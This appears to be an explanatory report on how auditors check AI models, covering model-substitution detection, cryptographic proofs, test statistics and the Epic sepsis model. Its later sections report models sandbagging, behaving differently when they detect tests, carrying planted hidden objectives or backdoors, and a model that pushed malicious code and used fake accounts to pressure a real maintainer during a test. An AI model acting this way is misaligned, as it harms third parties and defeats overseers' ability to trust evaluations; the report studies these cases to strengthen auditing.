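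The cheapest way for an auditor to get evidence that the model in use is the one tested is to become a customer. The auditor opens ordinary accounts, spreads new questions over several weeks of normal-looking use, and compares the answers with those from the audit. This costs the usual price of the service plus staff time. A sepsis model has no public accounts, but a hospital that already uses it could run the auditor's test records without telling the developer. Terms of service may forbid such tests, so the audit contract should allow them without naming dates or accounts.

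A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so two different answers to one question do not imply two models. The auditor has to compare patterns across many answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test in which the auditor ranks each answer from the service among a trusted copy's answers to the same prompt. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, and too many high or low ranks suggest a substitute. The paper applies the test to three major public services.

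The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a retrained version or a different company's model, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). A provider can also use the substitute for only a fraction of requests, which no single answer reveals. Honest differences make the comparison harder, because providers legitimately add hidden instructions or adjust how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate the two by giving each response a score:

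(surprisal of the response − surprisal of a typical response) ÷ standard deviation

Surprisal measures how improbable a text is under the claimed model. A change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, whereas responses from a substitute model have unusual scores individually. In the paper's comparison, other tests that tolerated the same honest settings had no power to detect, from 200 requests, a provider that replaced 10% of answers.

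Two hundred requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $5 at $25 per million tokens, so the main difficulty is getting a trusted copy. Anyone can download an open model, but if the model is secret, the auditor needs the developer to supply samples or scores from the audited version.

The choice of questions also matters. *Trust from afar* describes tests on variants of GPT-2, an early language model. One variant had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. It passed every ordinary set of questions, but a single query designed to look for triggers exposed it. The paper also concludes that no statistical test can rule out that a developer switched models for the audit.

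### Fingerprints and sealed chips

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight in a model's file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The developer can therefore publish the string as a fingerprint of its model without revealing the weights. This is called a commitment, because the developer can't later claim that the string came from a different model.

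An auditor with access to the weights computes a fingerprint of the weights file during the audit, then returns months later and computes it again from the file on the live servers to check that the two match. This takes minutes of computing time. But the matching file may sit unused while another model answers customers. Harmless changes, such as compressing the weights for a different chip, also alter the fingerprint, so the developer has to publish one for every version it serves.

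*TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it generates text. Another party can check them using a fraction of the original computation. That party would normally also need the model's weights, so the method suits an auditor with white-box access better than a customer.

Secure hardware can connect the fingerprint to the running model through a process called attestation. Some processors have a sealed area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the model starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software and weights inside this area and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one from the audit. In benchmarks on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, running models this way slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%, so a developer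 could do it all the time.

Attestation depends on trust in the manufacturer and on the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors by attaching equipment worth less than $1,000 to the memory. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report. This weakness is serious if the developer keeps the machine in its own building, but less so if an unrelated cloud company hosts it.

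### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify a model's answer mathematically instead of trusting the chip that produced it. The answer results from a very long series of calculations. The provider encodes the whole series so that a single mistake would corrupt much of the encoding, and the checker examines a few places that the provider cannot choose. If those places are consistent, the chance that the calculation was wrong is negligible. Random numbers in the encoding hide the model's weights, so the checker learns only that they match the published fingerprint.

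South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) had already used such proofs to show that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score on a test. The obstacle was the computation required, especially for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that a team from Anthropic and several partners built to reduce that computation. The team tested it on the public weights of Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the leaderboard dispute. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

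Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the current costs:

| Step | Who does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | The provider, once per model | About 39 minutes, which covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Prove the answers | The provider | One H100 handles about 110 tokens a second, which takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as answering |
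| Check a proof | Anyone, without the weights | A download of about 19 MB and 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, plus a 6.5 MB download once per model |

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a proof for a 1,024-token request costs less than a cent. But a company that proved every answer would need more than 70 extra chips for each chip it now uses, so proofs make more sense for spot checks.

FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). That is too short for most long documents and for agents that work for hours. The start-up Attestable gives a limit of 16,000 tokens for its system, according to figures collected in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

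An auditor should also ask who has verified the checking program. The FlashProve team used Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's main guarantees. But as Pogorelec reports, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

Developers have their own reason to adopt this technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that it would help them detect insiders who tamper with a model, and considers it feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running.

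### From commitment to spot check

Suppose a vendor's language model reads short job applications and answers "interview" or "reject". An audit that uses these proofs could run as follows:

1. On 1 March the vendor commits to its weights and publishes the fingerprint.
2. During March the auditor submits 2,000 test applications. The vendor supplies a proof with each answer, and the auditor checks it against the fingerprint.
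3. The auditor prints the fingerprint in the report, next to the results.
4. From April the vendor gives employers a signed receipt for every answer, which records the application, the answer and the time.
5. In July the auditor collects receipts directly from the employers, draws 300 at random and asks the vendor to prove those answers within a day.
6. The auditor checks the 300 proofs and treats a missing or invalid one as a failure until the vendor explains it.

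The vendor sends every answer before it learns which ones the auditor will check, so it can't use the audited model only for those. This works because FlashProve can produce proofs after the answers are sent. The receipts have to come from employers, because a vendor that supplied its own records could leave out the answers it can't prove.

If a share *ρ* of the answers came from another model, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − *ρ*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 300 checks, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching a vendor that substitutes 1% of its answers, but only a 26% chance if it substitutes 0.1%. At FlashProve's speeds, generating the 300 proofs would take up to 47 minutes on one H100, and the auditor would need about 85 minutes to check them.

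If the vendor updates the model in May, it publishes a new fingerprint. The July check can then show which version employers were using, but the March results do not cover the new version, which the auditor has to test separately.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The 300 proofs establish only which weights produced the answers, so all of them could be valid even if the model rejected every woman. The tests in March are the only evidence of whether the weights are good.

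The software around the model may also have changed. The vendor could add a hidden instruction to each application, filter the answers or cut off the second page before the model reads it. An employer could raise its cut-off score. A proof that covers the exact input would expose a change to the application, including the swapped inputs that Goyal and colleagues could not detect from yes-or-no answers, but it would not cover what happens to the answer afterwards. Attestation has weaker security, but it can help here because the sealed area can hold the filters and instructions as well as the model. An auditor who worries about both problems could ask for continuous attestation and proofs for a random sample.

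Neither method would have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the cars in the laboratory ran the same software as the cars on the road. A language model can likewise behave differently with the same weights if it detects a test. An auditor with 300 valid proofs therefore still needs to send some queries that look like a customer's.

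## Designing the tests and working out what they can show

Once an auditor knows which model is answering, they have to decide how many tests to run and whose questions or records to use. The number of tests is mostly a matter of arithmetic and depends on how rare failures must be to meet the criterion. Choosing the questions or records requires knowing who will use the model, and a mistake there can invalidate the results no matter how many tests the auditor runs.

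### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of uses. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about:

3 ÷ *n*

If a model passes n independent, randomly chosen tests without a failure, auditors can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model with a higher failure rate could still produce a clean run, but the chance is below 5%.

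| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

The true failure rate may be zero, but no number of clean trials can establish that. Whether 1,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. Clumsy translations at that rate would hardly matter, but wrong drug doses would.

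One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so a test plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,700 trials to reach a bound of 1 in 1,000. The auditor should fix the number of trials in advance and report every run. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer can restart after each failed run, the chance of at least one clean run in five attempts is 23%.

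Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test sets for language models. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no harmful answers gives an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on the rate of such answers. A model that gave a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a clean run. The largest set has 2,100 items, which gives a bound of about 1 in 700. These tests are large enough to detect faults that occur once in 100 prompts but far too small to rule out rare catastrophes. For those, Kaur thinks developers should provide other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger tests.

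Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more data than setting a bound on the failure rate of one. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Sampling error in a comparison of groups

Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, for an impact ratio of 0.80. If the two groups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ people and selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is:

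√[(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*n*₂*p*₂)]

Multiplying and dividing the ratio by *e*<sup>1.96 × standard error</sup> gives a 95% interval.

| People in each group | 95% interval for a ratio of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

With 100 people in each group, the data could come from a tool that seriously disadvantages women or one that slightly favours them. With 10,000, the auditor can be sure that there is a gap of about a fifth, but still can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

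The smaller group largely determines the width of the interval. In New York City's worked example, only 17 Native American women applied, so their ratio of 0.789 has an interval of 0.44 to 1.40. Data on another 10,000 white men, the group with the highest selection rate, would hardly narrow it. The auditor can instead collect records over a longer period or, if the tool accepts them, submit made-up applications. Otherwise the auditor can only report that the data are inconclusive.

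Making many comparisons creates the opposite problem, because some will look bad by chance. If a tool treated everyone equally and each of the 23 ratios in the city's template independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 69%. The real figure is probably lower because the city's groups overlap.

A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This widens each interval. With 100 people per group, an interval of 0.59 to 1.09 becomes roughly 0.49 to 1.30. An auditor can avoid much of this widening by naming the few most important comparisons before seeing any results. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals and corrected comparisons for language-model tests, so even an auditor without statistical staff has little reason to omit them.

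### Test items that fail together

These formulas assume independent tests, but people who write tests often make dozens of variants from one template. A model that fails one variant will tend to fail the others. The standard correction is the design effect, by which the auditor divides the number of items:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates with 25 variants each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones. If no prompt produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 1,000. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final figure.

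Repeated answers to the same question also increase the standard error. According to a 2024 paper by Miller that *evalci* cites, standard errors that account for repetition can be more than three times as large as the ones people usually report. An auditor would expect a standard error three times as large from a ninth of the data.

The report also has to state the unit it counts, such as prompts or responses. For Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, Anthropic disclosed that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that it did not disclose how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That figure would be closer to what users experience, because a user receives one response to a prompt.

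### Matching the population of use

A confidence interval applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the tests. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Spanish and the auditor asks 3,000 questions in English, the clean result is correct for English speakers but doesn't cover the half of a clinic's patients who speak Spanish. Asking another 300,000 questions in English would narrow the interval but still wouldn't test the Spanish answers.

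Where possible, the auditor should draw cases at random from recent real use, including the incomplete records that a cleaned test set would leave out. The auditor also needs to define success correctly. In the best-known audit of a medical model, the results differed greatly from the developer's figures, mainly because the audit and the developer used different definitions of the illness and its starting time.

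### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it roughly 80% of the time.

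Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model before anyone outside the company had evaluated it adequately. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did so at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. External validation tests a model on people from a place that was not involved in building it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

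The AUROC was 0.63, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.64. At the alert threshold studied, a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only about 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they responded to every high score and looked for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

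Chance cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures, because both samples were very large. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had timed its start by when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had so learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful.

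Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. But the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. Epic had itself recommended a threshold of 6, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

A model can rank patients poorly and still help some of them. Epic's better argument, reported by TechTarget, was that the model would probably have caught 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 who set off an alert. Epic also cited a study at another health system that associated the model with lower mortality, an outcome the Michigan team had not measured.

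Later studies of the first version were mostly unfavourable. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The model flagged only 14.7% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Most patients were Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, and they probably differed from the patients whose records Epic used to build the model. The study can't show how much of the poor result this explains, because the setting and the definition of sepsis also differed.

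Another Michigan study, of 77,582 patients, tested whether the model was relying on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reports that the model's AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. According to HealthITAnalytics, when the researchers used only data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, accuracy fell to around 53%, which is barely better than guessing. An auditor of any early-warning model should repeat this check.

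Epic started work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, with an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites, so Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86 was a fair guide this time.

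But performance varied a lot between sites. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so neither could safely copy the other's threshold. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases rather than 60%.

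The unit of analysis can also change the result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version in 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one when judged by each patient's highest score, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one when judged hour by hour. The hourly result is closer to what a ward nurse would experience. Unlike the four earlier sites, these hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, and tuning might have improved both results.

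TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a 2026 review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. That is a fair objection to applying that figure to the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

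### Tests chosen to provoke failure

A random sample of real use is the best way to estimate how often a model fails ordinary users, but a poor way to find faults that take a deliberate search to uncover. If one request in a million contains a trick that unlocks instructions for a weapon, 3,000 random requests have a 0.3% chance of including it, while a skilled tester might find it in an afternoon.

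Deliberate attacks, known in the industry as red teaming, are therefore better when failures are rare and severe, or when some users will search for weaknesses. They are also better for testing a claim that a model cannot do something, because one reproducible success disproves the claim.

A failed attack campaign is harder to interpret. Kaur asks how often the same campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If the rates were, for illustration, 90% and 10%, a failed campaign would be nine times as likely with the safe model, which is strong evidence from a single trial. If they were 90% and 85%, it would be only 1.5 times as likely. An auditor can measure the success rate against an unsafe model by running the campaign on a model known to have the fault, but developers almost never publish such results. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the tester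 sends 100 messages, because each message depends on the last reply.

The share of attacks that succeed in a test doesn't measure how often a system fails in use. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that it often can't be used even to compare two systems, because it depends on the choice of attacks, the definition of success and the judge that applies it. If an attack works on 1% of attempts, a tester who tries it once per request will report a success rate of about 1%, while one who tries it 100 times per request and counts any success will report about 63% for the same model.

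To estimate how often attacks will make the model fail in use, the auditor also needs to know how often real users attack it. If 40% of attacks succeed and one request in 10,000 is an attack, the model fails on one request in 25,000, or 4,000 times a day at 100 million requests a day. But if someone posts the method online, the number of attacks could quickly multiply. The auditor should therefore report the results of attacks separately from those of random sampling.

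### Errors in automated grading

Auditors often use another language model to grade thousands of answers. Its mistakes do not cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a 40-point difference in accuracy would appear as 24 points.

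The auditor can correct for this by having people mark a sample of the same answers. The sample provides two numbers: the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless answers it passes. The estimate of the true rate is then:

(flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 7% of 2,000 answers, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.85, or 2.4%, and about 70% of the flags are false alarms.

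The size of the human-checked sample matters more here than the number of answers the grader marks. If people checked 100 harmful and 200 harmless answers, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from 0 to 5.7%. Having the grader mark a million answers would lower the upper limit only to 5.3%, whereas having people check 2,000 harmless answers instead of 200 would narrow the interval to 0.7–4.2%. Ignoring the grader's errors is much worse than having a wide interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations in which uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the grader was badly biased.

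The human sample has to include answers that the grader passed, because an auditor who checks only the flagged answers can't find the errors the grader missed. The human markers should not see the grader's marks. The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the sample and the full test, which may not hold if the full test has harder questions. It treats the human marks as correct, so the auditor needs a rule for settling disagreements between doctors.

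### Recognising weak testing

A result with no uncertainty interval is a warning sign, though a reader who knows the number of trials can often work out a rough one. A report that gives no sample size is worse, because "no harmful outputs" could describe 20 trials or 20,000. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and cases.

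A relying party should also ask whether the developer had the test data. A developer that has the questions can train the model on them, sometimes by accident because copies of public tests circulate online. The auditor can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. For a model that learns from a hospital's records, the auditor can test on patients who arrived after the training data ended, as Wong, Currey and colleagues did.

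An average can obscure a model's poor performance for one group. At the Boston-area hospitals, Epic's second version caught 62% of sepsis cases overall at the threshold the researchers used, but 67% among patients over 69 and only 35% among those under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, so the interval is wide (about 24% to 49%), but even its upper end is well below the overall rate.

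## Auditing models that behave differently when tested

Passing every test puts an upper bound on a model's likely failure rate in ordinary use only if the model treats a test like any other request. Some language models can detect when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. This is a problem for auditors when it changes how the model behaves. The model may follow rules more closely than it would in ordinary use, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities. For example, a model that could help design a weapon might fail the questions about weapons and be released with weaker safeguards than it needs.

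A simple credit-scoring model cannot detect an audit unless its maker builds that in, as Volkswagen built test detection into its diesel cars. But a language model processes everything in its input, including e-mail addresses and file names, and can learn, without anyone intending it, to respond to signs of an audit.

Suppose a model passes *n* tests without a failure, but recognises a share *a* of them and never fails those. Only the other tests provide any information about its behaviour in use, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 ÷ *n* to:

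3 ÷ [*n*(1 − *a*)]

For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000 if the model recognises none of them as tests and 1 in 100 if it recognises 90%, but there is no bound if it recognises all of them.

A model that recognises every test is not a problem for auditors if it behaves the same anyway, a property that cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and an auditor needs to know both.

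### Who the model thinks is asking

Coding assistants often receive the user's e-mail address along with the request. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues made use of this in a Transluce experiment in August 2026, reported in *User awareness in frontier models*. They created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Two Claude models did four kinds of task, with 100 items for each identity. The models predicted what they would do in a dilemma, estimated their chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer, or responded to a borderline harmful request.

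When the user seemed to be a well-known person in AI, the model was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident in its predictions of its own conduct than when the user seemed to be an ordinary American. Its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. These differences are too consistent to be due to chance, but too small to reverse the conclusions of most audits.

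Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence fell by 5 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than with an ordinary user. With Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, it treated them as suspicious 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, and reported confidence fell in 22.

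The confidence figures are a model's predictions about its own behaviour, and it may behave differently. Zhong and colleagues also found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tested. But many safety tests use invented people at invented companies, and these tests could miss behaviour that only a real identity triggers. An auditor can check for this with little extra work by repeating a random share of the tests under several realistic identities and reporting any difference.

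Reading the model's reasoning is a poor substitute for this check. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned a test in only 1.5% of trials and the user's identity in 0.84%, although the researchers could see only summaries of the two models' reasoning. In the wider comparison, 64% of the reasoning traces from an older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user's identity. Less than 3% of the traces from the newest Claude and GPT models did, but those models' answers still changed with the user.

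### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) challenged several models to hack a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with internet access deliberately enabled, which was its standard practice at the time. UK AISI later found that in 10 of those runs an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs.

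In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona", so it might have carried out the attack because it honestly thought the maintainer was part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by replaying the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

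With enough of this information, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced attacks to 3 samples in 25. The mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the attack. Five of the six other models in the replay also often attacked after saying an attack would cause harm, so an auditor should not rely on asking a model what it would do.

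Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less.

Three of those four were Claude models released after Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit this apparently large improvement to better training, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise that the challenge was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

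Awareness can also bias a result in the other direction, because a model that treats a scenario as involving no real people may attack more often than it would in use. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its rate of 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. This advice is sensible because Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated.

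### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

An ordinary audit can't reveal how many faults the auditor missed, because nobody has a full list of them. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed quirks in the system that scores a model's answers during training. One of these quirks, listed in *Diff Mining* (2026), was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate was completely inappropriate. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the team with only black-box access did not. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which mattered more. The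 experiment also did not include a model without a hidden objective, so it could not measure false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game run by UK AISI and its partners. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models.

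The auditors judged one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, flagged all three honest models, and declared the other sandbagger the only model fit to deploy. That sandbagger had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes, so its poor results looked natural.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of the sandbagger they had missed. But they dropped their suspicion of the other sandbagger and still flagged two honest models, so they judged two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that the same training would have exposed the second sandbagger if they had had time to try it on the right task. The training also improved some of the honest models, so a jump in performance does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and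 colleagues recommend such training mainly for measuring what a model can really do.

Newer studies have used many more models or subtler faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent acted as the auditor and made ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less, partly because the agent often failed to use their findings well. The scoring is generous because it doesn't penalise wrong guesses, whereas in a real audit each could be a false accusation.

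In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations. Five fixed sets of black-box tests never detected the behaviour unless the auditor knew who the politician was, and even then no test succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. Because each test was attempted only 30 times, a test that never detected the behaviour could still have a true detection rate of up to about 10%.

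| Study | What the auditors had | Planted flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams | No clean model |
| Marks and colleagues | Black-box access | 0 of 1 team | No clean model |
| Taylor and colleagues | Model internals, but no training | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 3 of 3 honest models |
| Taylor and colleagues | Permission to train the models | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 2 of 3 honest models |
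| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat access; best added tool | 35.5% of runs; 58% | Wrong guesses not penalised |
| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed black-box tests, politician unknown | 0% | 0% on untrained models |
| Lamerton and Roger | The same tests, politician known | 0% to 17% | 0% on untrained models |

False alarms matter as much as misses. In the sandbagging game, honest models were more likely to be flagged than sandbaggers, so a flag was not useful evidence of sandbagging. Five models are far too few to estimate a general error rate, but enough to show that auditors need to test their suspicions against clean models.

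More recent methods look for traces of training. *Diff Mining* compares a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, and finds words such as "chocolate" that point to the objectives planted in the 2025 game. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) found internal features that identified three planted objectives in two models. Suppressing those features reduced the rate of planted behaviour from 100% to zero, and the rate on matched control prompts was zero throughout. But the study began with prompts that brought out each objective, which an auditor searching for an unknown fault would not have.

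Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A password-locked model may recover its abilities more readily than one that sandbags without being deliberately trained to. But a model that had to work out its own strategy might reveal it in its reasoning, and these models did not need to work one out.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that even the best auditor cannot detect some planted faults. One of its constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature, but anyone can check it to confirm that the message came from that holder.

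Suppose a dishonest contractor builds a lending model for a bank and adds a step that looks for a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the application, such as the last digits of its numbers. If the signature is there, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as an honest model. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two models differ. Cryptographers assume that no efficient method can forge one, so no practical number of queries would reveal the backdoor.

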